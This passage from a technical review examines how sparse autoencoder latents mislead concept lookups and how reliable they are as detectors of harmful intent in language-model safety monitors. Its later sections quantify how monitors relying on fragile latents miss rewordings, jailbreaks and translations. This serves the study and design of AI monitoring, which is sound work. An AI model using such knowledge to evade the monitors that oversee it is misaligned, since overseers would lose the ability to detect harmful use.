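where c is common to all the concepts and $u_i$ is specific to one. All these parts have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Then

$$\cos(v_i, v_j) = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8, \qquad \cos(v_i, c) = \frac{2}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.89, \qquad \cos(v_i, u_i) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.45$$

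If the dictionary has one latent for c and one for each $u_i$, every search returns the latent for c, even though nothing is wrong with the SAE. The cosine of 0.89 makes this false match look convincing.

If each concept direction has a common part of length a and a specific part of length b, the cosine between two concept directions is a²/(a² + b²). The common latent matches a concept direction more closely than the specific latent does when a is greater than b, which is when this cosine is above 0.5. A team can compute these cosines before it looks up any latents.

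Feature splitting makes hubs appear at a lower similarity between concepts. If four perpendicular latents share the specific part equally, each has only half its length, so the common latent is the best match once a is more than half of b. This happens once the cosine between unrelated concepts exceeds 0.2.

### Contrast sets that differ in format

A common part can come from any difference that recurs between the positive and negative texts. Smith and colleagues found such a difference while preparing data to detect harmful intent. They took harmful prompts from the HarmBench benchmark and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests to an assistant. One of the latents that best separated the two sets seemed to respond to question marks. Only Alpaca contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. The sets also differed in other formatting, such as whether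 prompts ended in brackets, so the team normalised the formatting to remove these cues.

Smith and colleagues found this latent from its activations, but the same fault would affect a difference of means. Suppose 40% of the harmless prompts and none of the harmful ones end in a question mark, and each question mark adds a vector of length 5 to the activations that the team averages. The harmless mean then contains 0.4 × 5 = 2 units of the question-mark direction, and subtracting it from the harmful mean gives the harmful direction −2 units. A search by absolute cosine returns the question-mark latent. A search that accepts only positive cosines could return a latent that points the opposite way, such as one for instructions. If the team estimated directions for fraud, poisons and stalking from the same two collections, all three would contain the same −2 units.

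A person who reads the texts that activate a question-mark latent will probably notice the problem, but this would be harder with a dense latent that has no clear meaning. Ordinary probes can also reveal such faults without an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results by running one over a large body of text and reading the highest-scoring passages.

Using one set of negative texts for every concept could also give all the estimated directions a shared component unrelated to the concepts. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, uses the same negative examples for all concepts, and a different model wrote the positive ones. Every difference of means could therefore include the difference in style between the two models. The benchmark does not test for this, so the size of any such component is unknown.

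Mislabelled data can also reverse a concept direction. In an early version of Henry's data, about 72% of the pairs for exfiltration (smuggling data out) had their labels reversed. If the reversed pairs are otherwise like the rest, the mean difference over all pairs is 0.28 − 0.72 = −0.44 times the true one, so the estimated direction is exactly backwards. A search by absolute cosine would not reveal this, because it ignores sign.

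### Subtracting the average direction

The simplest remedy for a common component is centring, which subtracts the average of all the concept directions from each one. In the example above, the average contains 2c, so c disappears completely. For K concepts, the cosine between a centred direction and its specific part becomes

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{K}}$$

With ten concepts, centring the directions by subtracting their mean raises each direction's cosine similarity with the part specific to its concept from 0.45 to 0.95, and each search returns the right latent. With only two concepts, the similarity after centring is 0.71, because each centred direction is half of its own specific part minus half of the other concept's. A direction for fraud therefore becomes a direction for "fraud rather than poisons".

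Centring works less well when the selection of concepts is unbalanced. If eight of ten concepts concern chemistry and share a chemistry component of length 1, the average contains 0.8 of that component. Subtracting the average leaves the eight with 0.2 and gives the other two −0.8, even though they have nothing to do with chemistry.

More seriously, centring and the other corrections for hubs can remove the signal a safety team wants. If fraud, poisons and stalking all involve an intent to hurt someone, the average of their directions contains that intent as well as any difference in format, so subtracting it removes both. The team could instead calculate the average from harmless concepts, using data with the same difference in format. If h is the intent to hurt, a harmful concept has the direction 2c + h + $u_i$. The harmless average is close to 2c, so subtracting it leaves h + $u_i$.

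This works only if the common part has about the same length for every concept. If one concept's direction contains 3c, subtracting 2c leaves c behind. Projecting c out of each direction removes the common part whatever its length, but also removes any part of the concept itself that lies along c.

### Sampling error along high-variance directions

Directions can also match the wrong latent because the sample is small. As with the ranking of single latents by mean difference, the error depends on the numbers of positive and negative texts, n₊ and n₋. For whole activation vectors, its covariance matrix is

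$$\Sigma\left(\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}\right)$$

The error therefore has the same shape as the variation in the activations, and is largest where they vary most.

Suppose the activations have a total variance of 100, with 70 of it along the first principal component, the low end of the range that Delisle and Tan found. With 50 texts in each class, the error along this component has a variance of 70 × 0.04 = 2.8, or a standard deviation of 1.67. The remaining 30 units of variance produce an error of typical length 1.10, but this error is spread over thousands of dimensions, so very little of it lies along any one direction.

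If the true difference has length 1 and is perpendicular to the component, the estimated direction typically has a cosine of 0.75 with the component and 0.45 with the true difference. The error along the component would be larger than the true difference for about 55% of concepts. With 1,000 texts in each class, this would happen for fewer than 1% of concepts.

Gemma 2 2B has two opposite latents along this component, so one of them is a close match whichever sign the error has. In the example, if each concept has its own sample of texts, 100 unrelated concepts would give each latent about 27 matches. If all the concepts share their negative texts, half of the error variance comes from those texts, and this part of the error is the same in every concept direction. The errors will then tend to have the same sign, and one of the two latents will get most of the matches. Centring removes the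 shared part of the error but leaves the rest.

The example depends on which tokens the team uses. If the team leaves out the few tokens with extremely large values, the variance along the first component may be much smaller. Sampling error can explain only some hubs, since most dense latents don't point along that component.

Matched pairs reduce the error because anything the two texts in a pair share cancels out. If the two texts' values along the first component have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation in the example falls from 1.67 to 0.53.

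### Checking a direction on two halves of the data

One can estimate the size of the sampling error by splitting the pairs in half and comparing the two directions. With n pairs in each half, their expected cosine is roughly

$$\frac{1}{1 + r/n}$$

where r is the total variance of the pair differences divided by the squared length of their true mean. Henry fitted a curve of this form and found a median r of about 49 for Gemma 2 2B, compared with 3.3 for GPT-2. To reach a cosine of 0.95, one needs 19r pairs, or about 930 for a typical concept in Gemma 2 2B and 63 in GPT-2. An independent pilot gave a higher r for Gemma, about 81.

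These figures suggest that sampling error alone does not produce many hubs in Henry's data. With all 250 pairs and r = 49, the error is about 0.44 times as long as the true difference. Henry found that the pair differences in Gemma spread over the equivalent of 20 to 78 axes, compared with 3 to 14 in other models, so only a small part of the error should lie along any one latent. In the other models, the error is more concentrated but much shorter. Sampling error is likely to be a bigger problem for a team with a few dozen unpaired examples.

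Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, used samples of about that size, though theirs were paired. They wrote or translated pairs of pleased and annoyed messages on 25 topics, split the pairs into halves of about 30 with each topic in only one half, and compared the directions estimated from the two halves. At the last token, the average cosine similarity ranged across four models from 0.74 to 0.87 for English, 0.59 to 0.76 for Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba.

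In one model, the two sentiment directions estimated from different Yoruba samples had an average cosine of only 0.10, yet a classifier trained on the same layer still predicted sentiment with 62.5% accuracy. Different samples can therefore produce useful classifiers but almost unrelated directions. Logistic regression weights were less reproducible than the difference of means in all 23 comparisons, and clearly so in 17. This is another reason to use the difference of means to look up latents, although the result covers only one concept and one classifier setting.

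A direction can be reproducible without representing the intended concept. When Said and colleagues averaged over all tokens in Yoruba texts, the direction at one layer had a split-half cosine of 0.943, but it also had a cosine of 0.997 with the direction for sentence length. Their average included special tokens, and if the token at the start has a very large activation vector, it would contribute less to the average of a longer text. A recurring difference in format makes a direction more reproducible because it appears in both halves of the data. In the earlier example with 2c, the directions from the two halves would have a cosine of 0.8 even if everything apart from 2c were noise.

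### Whitening both sides

Searching the decoder directions with a whitened filter reduces matches to high-variance latents, but the filter is not a pattern. Its sampling error has a covariance proportional to Σ⁻¹, so it is largest along the directions where the activations vary least. A better option is to whiten both the difference of means δ and each decoder direction d before comparing them:

$$\frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} d}{\sqrt{(\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta)(d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d)}}$$

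After whitening, the sampling error is equally large in every direction. In the example with 50 texts per class, suppose the model has 2,304 dimensions and the other 30 units of variance are spread evenly. The estimated direction then has a whitened cosine of about 0.67 with the true difference and typically about 0.015 with the first principal component.

This calculation assumes that the covariance matrix is known. A matrix estimated from 400 labelled texts has no inverse in 2,304 dimensions, so the team has to regularise it or estimate the covariance from a large body of unlabelled text instead.

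Whitening also reduces the effect of format differences that are inconsistent within a class. In the Alpaca example, 40% of harmless prompts have question marks, so that class varies a lot along the question-mark direction, and whitening gives the direction less weight. If every harmless prompt were a question, neither class would vary much along this direction, and whitening would give it more weight.

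### Listing the latents in a difference

A team does not have to reduce a direction to one latent. The decoder is linear, so the difference between the mean reconstructions of the two classes is exactly

$$\sum_j (\bar z_j^{\,+} - \bar z_j^{\,-})\,d_j$$

where each term is a latent's difference in mean activation times its decoder direction. Sorting the terms by length would list the question-mark latent first and the latent for the concept after it, whereas a search for the nearest direction returns only the first. The list leaves out whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

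*Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) trains a classifier on the latents and multiplies its weights by the decoder to get a direction in activation space. In this study of automatic graders for spoken English, concepts such as a speaker's first language were easier to classify from latents than from the original activations. But the direction still depends on the classifier's weights, which can be nonzero for latents unrelated to the concept. For example, if one latent fires for the concept plus some noise and another fires only for the noise, the classifier gives them weights of 1 and −1, and the direction then includes the second latent's decoder direction.

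### When the shared component is a real feature

The common component may not be an artifact. A model may well represent "this is an instruction", and a latent for it may be accurate. Labeling that latent a fraud detector is still a false match, because it represents instructions rather than fraud.

To find out whether the component belongs to the concept, a team needs data in which harm and format vary independently. It would collect harmful instructions, harmless instructions, harmful questions and harmless questions, and estimate the direction as

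$$v = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_{HI} - \mu_{BI}) + (\mu_{HQ} - \mu_{BQ})\right]$$

where H and B stand for harmful and benign, and I and Q for instruction and question. If format and harm have separate, additive effects, the format part cancels. The two differences in brackets should also point in similar directions. If they do not, the model may represent harm differently in questions and instructions, and no single direction will detect both well.

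If the directions for fraud, poisons and stalking still share a component, the cause could be an intent to hurt someone or some difference that the team did not balance, such as length or source. To help decide, the team can build directions for harmless topics, such as cooking or tennis, using the same writers, sources and choice of negatives. If these directions also contain the component, it probably comes from how the team collected the data. If only the directions for harmful concepts contain it, an intent to hurt someone becomes the better explanation.

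The meaning of a direction also depends on its negative examples. People who reviewed a sample of Henry's text pairs found that the negatives for moral valence were mostly morally bad rather than neutral. The resulting direction separates good from bad, so it can be stable and classify well without detecting whether a text involves morality. A direction for harmful intent has the same ambiguity if its negatives are all kind or helpful requests. Testing the matched latent on neutral requests, and on harmless requests that sound dangerous, would show whether it responds to harm or to the lack of kindness.

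## Whether a latent still fires when the wording changes

A latent matched to the right concept may still respond to only some ways of expressing it. Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Those texts can show that a latent fires on harmful requests, but not how many other harmful requests leave it silent. Feature sensitivity measures part of this gap. It is the probability that a latent active on a text stays active on a rewording with the same meaning:

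$$S_i = E_{x:\,A_i(x)=1}\,P_{x'}\left[A_i(x')=1\right]$$

where $A_i(x)$ is 1 when latent i is active on text x, and x′ is a random rewording of x. If a latent fires on 50 texts, each text has four rewordings, and the latent fires on 150 of those 200, its sensitivity is 0.75.

Sensitivity is measured starting from texts that the latent already fires on, so it can be high even when recall is low. A latent that fires on every request for a weapon, however phrased, but on no request for help with fraud has a sensitivity of 1 and poor recall for harmful intent. For the same reason, sensitivity can fail to reflect cases where absorption stops the latent from firing. A low false-alarm rate doesn't establish good coverage either. In tests on images, Zhang and colleagues found that latents could reject unfamiliar images while becoming much worse at detecting familiar ones.

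### Testing latents on new texts

Early tests of sensitivity relied on a written description of the latent. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), for instance, included a method that searches a dataset for passages that should activate the latent according to its description. If the latent doesn't fire on such a passage, the cause could be either the latent or the description. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) used example texts instead of a description. They gave a language model 15 short texts that activate a latent, with the activating tokens marked, and asked for new texts with the traits those examples share. The latent's score is the fraction of ten new texts on which it fires. The new texts aren't rewordings of the examples, so the test is somewhat broader than the definition above.

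The study includes a latent only if it fires on at least 15 texts in a sample of two million tokens, and if at least 90% of its examples still activate it when cut down to about ten tokens on either side of the activating token. In a JumpReLU SAE with about a million latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, only 2,061 of 10,000 sampled latents met both requirements. The second requirement probably excludes latents that need a long context, such as a latent for an intention that emerges over several turns of a conversation.

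Most of the remaining latents had high sensitivity, but scores ranged from 0 to 1. Of the 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. To check whether the new texts caused these failures, Tian and colleagues had people compare 62 texts that had failed to activate such latents with real examples, without knowing which were which. The raters judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the latent, so most of the failures seem to come from the latents.

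Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. The filters also removed more latents from the wider SAEs (79% compared with 51%), so the real difference may be larger if the excluded latents are less reliable. Sensitivity fell with width in all seven types of SAE tested, including Matryoshka SAEs. At a given width, SAEs with a higher L0 had slightly higher sensitivity. How often a latent fired was almost uncorrelated with its sensitivity (ρ = −0.06).

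### Raising k in a TopK SAE

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found a different pattern in TopK SAEs. They trained SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small at three widths and three values of k, with three random seeds for each combination. A language model paraphrased the test texts, and the researchers checked the paraphrases by hand. The table shows the average sensitivity of the latents they call rare, which have a density between 0.005 and 0.05.

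| Setting varied | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| k: 32, 64, 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width: 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

SAE width hardly affected the reliability of rare latents, but raising k from 32 to 128 lowered it by almost 15 percentage points. Over the same range of k, the reconstruction error of the widest SAEs fell from 1.35 to 0.89. A team that chose k to minimize reconstruction error would therefore have picked the SAE with the least reliable rare latents.

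Comparisons across k need care because changing k also changes which latents count as rare. It shifts the mean density, which ranges here from 0.26% to 4.2%. The researchers also averaged the activation vectors of all the tokens in a text and encoded the average, although they had trained the SAEs on single tokens. A latent that responds to one word contributes less to the average of a long text than to that of a short one. Rare-latent sensitivity also varies with the choice of texts. With a width of 12,288 and k = 128, the same SAEs scored 0.585 on one collection and 0.467 on another.

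### Latents close to the cutoff

In a TopK SAE, a latent can stop firing because another latent now scores higher. The following example shows the four highest latent scores in an SAE with k = 3 for a sentence about a footballer, before and after a small change in wording.

| Rank | Original sentence | Reworded sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sport, 5.10 | Sport, 5.00 |
| 2 | News report, 3.00 | News report, 3.10 |
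| 3 | Knee injury, 1.52 | Weekday, 1.53 |
| 4 | Weekday, 1.50 | Knee injury, 1.50 |

The score for "knee injury" has dropped by only 0.02, but the latent is now inactive. Its margin on the original sentence, meaning its score minus the highest score that missed the cutoff, was 0.02. The margin for "sport" was 3.60. A latent drops out when rewording reduces its margin by more than the margin itself. If the changes are roughly normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, the probability is

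$$P(\text{drop}) = \Phi\left(\frac{-m}{0.5}\right)$$

where m is the margin and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 48% for "knee injury" and 0.1% for "news report".

Huang and colleagues used the margin to predict which latents would drop out, and got an AUROC of 0.728 at layer 8 and between 0.747 and 0.850 at six other layers. When they divided the selected latents into eight equal groups by margin, 94.1% of the group closest to the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% of the farthest. Dropout rates like these would imply an AUROC of about 0.90. The reported values may be lower because the groups seem to include all 128 selected latents, some of which had negative scores. The SAE sets negative scores to zero after selection, so those latents were never active.

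Scores also tend to be closer together further down the ranking, so more latents are near the cutoff as k rises. The gap between the last selected latent and the first rejected one was below 0.01 for 10% of texts at k = 32 and for 54% at k = 128. But a larger k also lowers the cutoff, which helps latents that were already active stay active. With k = 4, "knee injury" would have remained active after the rewording. The average can still fall because the larger k adds latents that are close to the cutoff. The result therefore doesn't mean that a particular latent in a monitor would become less reliable at a higher k.

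### Training latents to keep their rank

The same study proposes a repair called pairwise rank stabilisation. During training, the SAE also sees pairs of texts with the same meaning. For each latent i that is active on the original, the loss gains a term

$$\lambda\left[\gamma - \left(a_i(x') - B(x')\right)\right]_+$$

where $a_i(x')$ is the latent's score on the rewording and B(x′) is a smooth average of the few scores just below the cutoff. The brackets set negative values to zero, so the term disappears once the latent is ahead of those competitors by γ. In the example, it would push "knee injury" back up the ranking.

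Rare-latent sensitivity rose from 0.585 to 0.707 on the texts used to choose the settings, and from 0.467 to 0.555 on new texts. Reconstruction was almost unchanged. The gain was much smaller on Qwen2.5 1.5B, where sensitivity was already 0.929, and there was none on Gemma 2 9B.

A small gap at the cutoff helps predict dropouts, but widening the gap is not enough to prevent them. Widening it halved the share of texts with a very small gap, but rare-latent sensitivity fell to 0.428 and the reconstruction error quadrupled. Rank stabilisation left that share unchanged.

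The repair may also make latents less selective. In a separate check, the share of rare latents that stayed active on a true paraphrase rose from 69.0% to 75.5%, but the share active on a paraphrase of unrelated text also rose, from 45.2% to 50.7%. The gap between the two grew only from 23.8 to 24.8 percentage points. Much of the gain may therefore come from latents that fire more readily on any text, which could cause more false alarms in a monitor.

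### Stable latents and specific latents

Latents with a density of at least 0.5 were far more stable than rare ones. Their sensitivity was 0.998 in SAEs with 3,072 latents and k = 32, and 0.956 in those with 12,288 latents and k = 128. Some of this stability is automatic. A latent that fires at random on a share f of texts has an expected sensitivity of f, so one that fires on 90% of texts would score 0.9 without responding to meaning at all. The correction that Zhang and Wang apply to precision also works here:

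$$\frac{S - f}{1 - f}$$

A sensitivity of 0.956 gives a corrected score of 0.91 if f is 0.5, but only 0.56 if f is 0.9. A high corrected score does not make a latent useful for detecting harm. For example, a latent that fires on English text would almost always still fire after the text was paraphrased in English.

This suggests that latents that fire more often are more stable under rewording but less specific. The evidence comes mostly from the extremes. Only 24 of the roughly 11,900 working latents in the widest SAEs at k = 128 had a density of 0.5 or more. Latents with densities between 0.05 and 0.5 had a sensitivity of 0.617, barely above the rare group's 0.585. That range includes many latents that count as dense by the usual cutoff of 0.1, so a dense latent is not necessarily stable.

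The rare latents were not especially specific either. They were active on 45% of the unrelated paraphrases, though averaging over tokens may have contributed to this. About 74% of the working latents were too rare to count in any group, so the study does not cover the latents most likely to represent narrow concepts. Some rare features may not have a latent at all. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, on artificial data, TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the true features and JumpReLU SAEs recovered fewer than 10%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

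### Fixed thresholds instead of rankings

JumpReLU SAEs don't rank latents, so one latent cannot displace another. A latent's margin is its score minus its own threshold. Huang and colleagues tested this margin on a public JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Rewording the text silenced 61.8% of the active latents in the tenth with the smallest margins, compared with 1.5% in the tenth with the largest. In both kinds of SAE, therefore, latents with small margins are more likely to stop firing when the wording changes.

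Whether rare latents are more fragile than common ones is less clear in JumpReLU SAEs. Tian and colleagues found almost no relation between frequency and sensitivity, but their largest SAE had so many latents that at most about 2% could have a density of 0.005 or more. Their result is therefore little evidence about how rare latents compare with very common ones. The two studies' disagreement about width and L0 also can't be due only to the type of SAE, because TopK SAEs were among the seven types in which sensitivity fell with width. The studies also differ in their test texts, their use of averaged activation vectors and the densities they cover, and neither team ran the other's test on its own SAEs.

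*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) gives an example of latents that are both fairly stable and fairly specific. The study used 300 sentences and the Gemma Scope 2 JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 3 27B, and recorded which latents were active on the last token. Of the latents active on an English sentence or its paraphrase, an average of 63% were active on both. If the two sets are the same size, about 77% of the latents active on a sentence stay active when it is reworded. Gemma Scope 2 has no high-frequency latents that could account for the overlap.

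Karne then looked at latents whose labels describe a topic or meaning. These latents failed to fire on 14.8% of English paraphrases at layer 16 and 7.3% at layer 53, and they did not fire on 77% to 96% of unrelated sentences. In the middle of the model, the median active latent had an activation 1.67 times its threshold, and only 11.6% were within 10% of their thresholds. But the study tested only latents that had already fired on both the English original and a Russian paraphrase, which biases the sample toward stable latents.

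Even these latents were less reliable in Serbian. At layer 53, they missed 25.6% of the sentences in Latin script and 34.6% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. The two versions match letter for letter, so the difference cannot come from meaning or wording. The latents' labels did not indicate that they would miss so many.

### Changes in whole sets of latents

Small additions to a text can stop many latents from firing. *Beyond a Bag of Features* compares sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel", using 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each. The additions typically silenced between 20% and 60% of the latents active on the noun, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The first adjective usually had the largest effect, and losses tended to grow in later layers.

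The results were similar for JumpReLU, TopK and ReLU SAEs. A TopK SAE may have to drop old latents to make room for new ones, but the other two types don't cap the number of latents that can fire. In artificial data with independent features, sufficiently wide ReLU SAEs mostly kept both features' latents when the features occurred together, so these losses are not inevitable.

Absorption probably explains only some of the losses, because Matryoshka SAEs, which should reduce absorption, had similar losses. Interference between overlapping directions is another possible cause. Adding random combinations of decoder directions to the activation vectors silenced latents but did not reproduce the increase in later layers. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, so the model may have already used that information by the time the latent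 went silent.

Some latents may also stop firing correctly, because the pattern they detect is gone. For example, a latent that responds to a noun directly after "a" should stop firing when an adjective comes between them. This would fit the large effect of the first adjective, since adding more does not change the grammar in the same way. Comparing "yellow shovel" with "red shovel" would show how much of the loss remains when the grammar stays the same.

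## What these behaviours do to a safety monitor

A monitor is easier to evade if it relies on a latent that doesn't activate on some rewordings. If the latent misses 15% of rewordings and the misses are independent, a person who tries ten wordings has an 80% chance of finding at least one that the monitor misses. Similar arithmetic shows how much dense latents, splitting, absorption and hubs weaken a monitor.

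### Estimating the errors

A latent that is active on 20% of tokens fires somewhere in practically every 100-token text, so a monitor can use it only with a threshold on the strength of its activation. If its activity on each token is independent, flagging only 5% of harmless 100-token texts requires a threshold so high that a given token exceeds it with a probability of

$$1 - 0.95^{1/100} \approx 0.0005$$

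Only about one in 390 of the latent's activations would exceed the threshold. If activation strengths follow an exponential distribution, the threshold is about six times their mean, so harmful text has to activate the latent far more strongly than ordinary text does to be flagged. The same threshold would flag 40% of harmless 1,000-token texts, so the right threshold also depends on text length. Real activations tend to come in runs, which makes these estimates somewhat too high. Even so, a threshold set on short prompts would probably be too low for long conversations.

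Splitting forces a team to combine latents. Suppose 20 latents each cover a twentieth of the harmful prompts, and each fires on 0.5% of harmless ones. If their false alarms are independent, a monitor that responds to any of the 20 has a false-alarm rate of

$$1 - 0.995^{20} \approx 9.5\%$$

For the full set of latents to flag only 5% of harmless prompts, each latent could fire on only 0.26% of them. Leaving some latents out would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss harmful prompts, and roughly 1% of alarms would be correct either way. Among a million prompts, 1,000 of them harmful, the full set would catch all 1,000 and also flag about 95,000 harmless prompts, while a single latent would catch 50 and flag about 5,000 harmless ones.

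With absorption, recall depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a general latent catches 95% of most kinds of harmful request but only 5% of one subtype, which a narrower latent has taken over. If that subtype makes up a share s of harmful requests, recall is

$$0.95(1 - s) + 0.05s = 0.95 - 0.9s$$

Overall recall is 90.5% if the subtype makes up 5% of the test set, but 68% if it makes up 30% of real cases. Even at 5%, the subtype accounts for half of all misses. A team that counts misses by subtype could notice this with very few examples. If the latent caught 95% of the subtype, the chance that it would miss at least four out of five examples would be about 3 in 100,000.

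Hubs matter most when a team runs several monitors. Suppose monitors for fraud, poisons and stalking each flag 1% of harmless prompts. If their false alarms are independent, at least two monitors will flag the same prompt about 300 times in a million harmless prompts. If the same hub causes all their false alarms, all three will flag the same 10,000 prompts, and a rule that treats a second alarm as confirmation will accept every false alarm. If the hub causes only half of each monitor's false alarms, at least two monitors will still flag about 5,000 of the same prompts.

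### Google DeepMind's harmful-intent study

Smith and colleagues tested latents as detectors of harmful intent in the same project where they tried penalising dense latents. A prompt counted as harmful if the user was asking for something harmful, whether or not the model would refuse. The team expected probes that use few latents to work well on unfamiliar data, because such probes are less able to fit accidental patterns in the training set.

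The team took the training prompts from HarmBench and Alpaca and removed differences in format, such as question marks. It modified some harmful prompts by adding jailbreaks, which are text meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. It also made some harmful prompts harmless by wrapping them in another instruction, such as a request to count the words. The resulting data had 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. A shifted test set of 3,850 examples came from other sources and used different jailbreaks and harmless wrappers. It included prompts that sound dangerous but are not.

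All the probes read layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B.

| Detector | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activation vectors | AUROC of 1.0 | AUROC of 0.999 |
| Best single latent | Much worse, even on the training data | Worse, though close in some cases after fine-tuning the SAE |
| Probe on 5 to 50 latents | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |
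| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | AUROC 0.002 lower than on the original vectors | AUROC 0.048 lower |

The team reports in its summary that about 20 latents are needed to fit the training data, although in the detailed results five were enough to close most of the gap. Ranking latents by mean difference worked about as well as choosing them with an L1-penalised classifier.

Because the original Gemma Scope SAEs had not been trained on the model's own chat responses, the team also fine-tuned them on chat data. Fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. On shifted data, it reduced the loss due to reconstruction from 0.048 to 0.039.

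A linear probe with an AUROC of 0.999 ranks a harmful prompt below a harmless one in about 1 of 1,000 pairs. A drop of 0.048 raises that to about 49.

### Which behaviours could explain the results

The loss from reconstruction is more likely to come from missing latents than from absorption or splitting. The dictionary may have no separate latent for some of the relevant features, whereas absorption and splitting leave the information in narrower latents, which the reconstruction includes. The SAE might also reconstruct unfamiliar text less accurately. Choosing the wrong latents cannot explain the loss, because a probe on the reconstruction can use all of them.

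Splitting and absorption better explain the results of the probes on a few latents. If harmful intent is spread over many latents, a handful could detect it in the training prompts but miss it in new jailbreaks. The same pattern would appear if the latents were sensitive to wording or matched the style of the training jailbreaks rather than the harm. Smith and colleagues do not report absorption or sensitivity for the latents they chose, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

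Dense latents probably did not cause most of the gap. Taking each latent's maximum over the prompt worked slightly better than reading only the token that ends the user's turn. If the main problem had been latents that fire somewhere in every prompt, reading a single token should have worked better.

The team also considers explanations other than a fault in the SAE. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses. It may depend on the labellers' judgement, although it would then be surprising that a linear probe generalises so well. The team suspects that several causes contributed.

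The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that such experiments do not test whether SAEs decompose activations well. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better sparse probes, because a classifier based on a few sensible concepts won't necessarily generalise better than a dense one. Marks thinks a fairer test would have people choose which latents to include or exclude, based on their understanding of them. Neel Nanda, of the DeepMind team, replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that such a large gap suggests the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

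The practical result for a monitoring team is the same on either view, because the linear probe was more accurate and took less compute. But the comparison was slightly unfair to the SAEs, since the researchers had used SAE latents to find and remove the formatting differences, which probably improved the linear probe too.

### Other comparisons with linear probes

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether someone who already has five ordinary probing methods would benefit from adding SAE probes. For each of 113 datasets, they chose the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score. With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 datasets, but the average test score was slightly lower than without SAE probes. Adding SAE probes also did not improve the average when training data were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other.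 When some labels were wrong, an SAE probe did no better than logistic regression.

A latent can fail on shifted data. In one example, the best latent for detecting the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text. On a French translation of the text, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. The label "living room" is therefore reasonable for English text, but the latent does not detect the concept across languages.

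They also tried something close to the test that Marks prefers, with a language model in place of a person. The model ranked eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were, and the researchers removed the least relevant ones. This raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while a third task seemed to need all eight latents. The gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift, so most of the problem probably lay in the relevant latents.

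Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes built on eight SAE designs for Gemma 2 2B, including Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant, so the comparison does not show that absorption is the main weakness of SAE probes. SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes, which fits the evidence that a very low L0 damages latents. However, a less sparse code also preserves more information, so this result does not settle which behaviour is responsible.

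SAEs look better when a probe can use the whole text. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic describe preliminary experiments on detecting harmful prompts about biological weapons. They trained classifiers on synthetic prompts, taking each latent's maximum over the prompt. The latents did slightly better than the original activations on synthetic test data, but slightly worse on prompts written by people. Their clearest advantage was on prompts translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64, where the AUROC was 0.96 for latents and 0.90 for activations.

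This advantage may have depended on the SAE's training data, which included extra biology text. Taking maximums also gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt, and the researchers suspect this made overfitting to the synthetic data easier.

In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI also found an advantage for SAEs. They trained a TopK SAE with about 512,000 latents on GPT-4o and tested it on harassment, violence, factual errors and sentiment. For the probes, they replaced TopK with a fixed threshold so that one latent could not displace another. Probes on each latent's maximum activation generally did better than ordinary probes on the last token. With plenty of training data, ten latents were enough for a competitive harassment detector, so splitting need not ruin a monitor.

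Sentiment was an exception when training data were scarce, probably because most of the relevant information was already in the last token. The SAE probes also did worse than ordinary probes in two of four tests on shifted data. In particular, they transferred poorly from English to other languages, the opposite of Anthropic's result on translated prompts.

Taking maximums of the original activations is a weak baseline, because a single coordinate usually has no meaning by itself. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore trained a probe that learns how much weight to give each token. On 60 datasets, SAE probes using maximums beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time. This fell to 8.7% when the token-weighting probe was added to the comparison. Tillman and Mossing did not test such a probe, so part of the advantage they found may come from using the whole text.

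*AxBench* compares detectors on 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 144 training examples per concept. The SAEs were not competitive, even though the concepts came from descriptions of their own latents, which should have favoured them. Difference of means was among the best methods. Some of the gap may reflect inaccurate descriptions. The supervised methods could also have learned to recognise the style of the model that wrote the positive examples, but that would not help with the test's unrelated uses of similar words, which the same model wrote.

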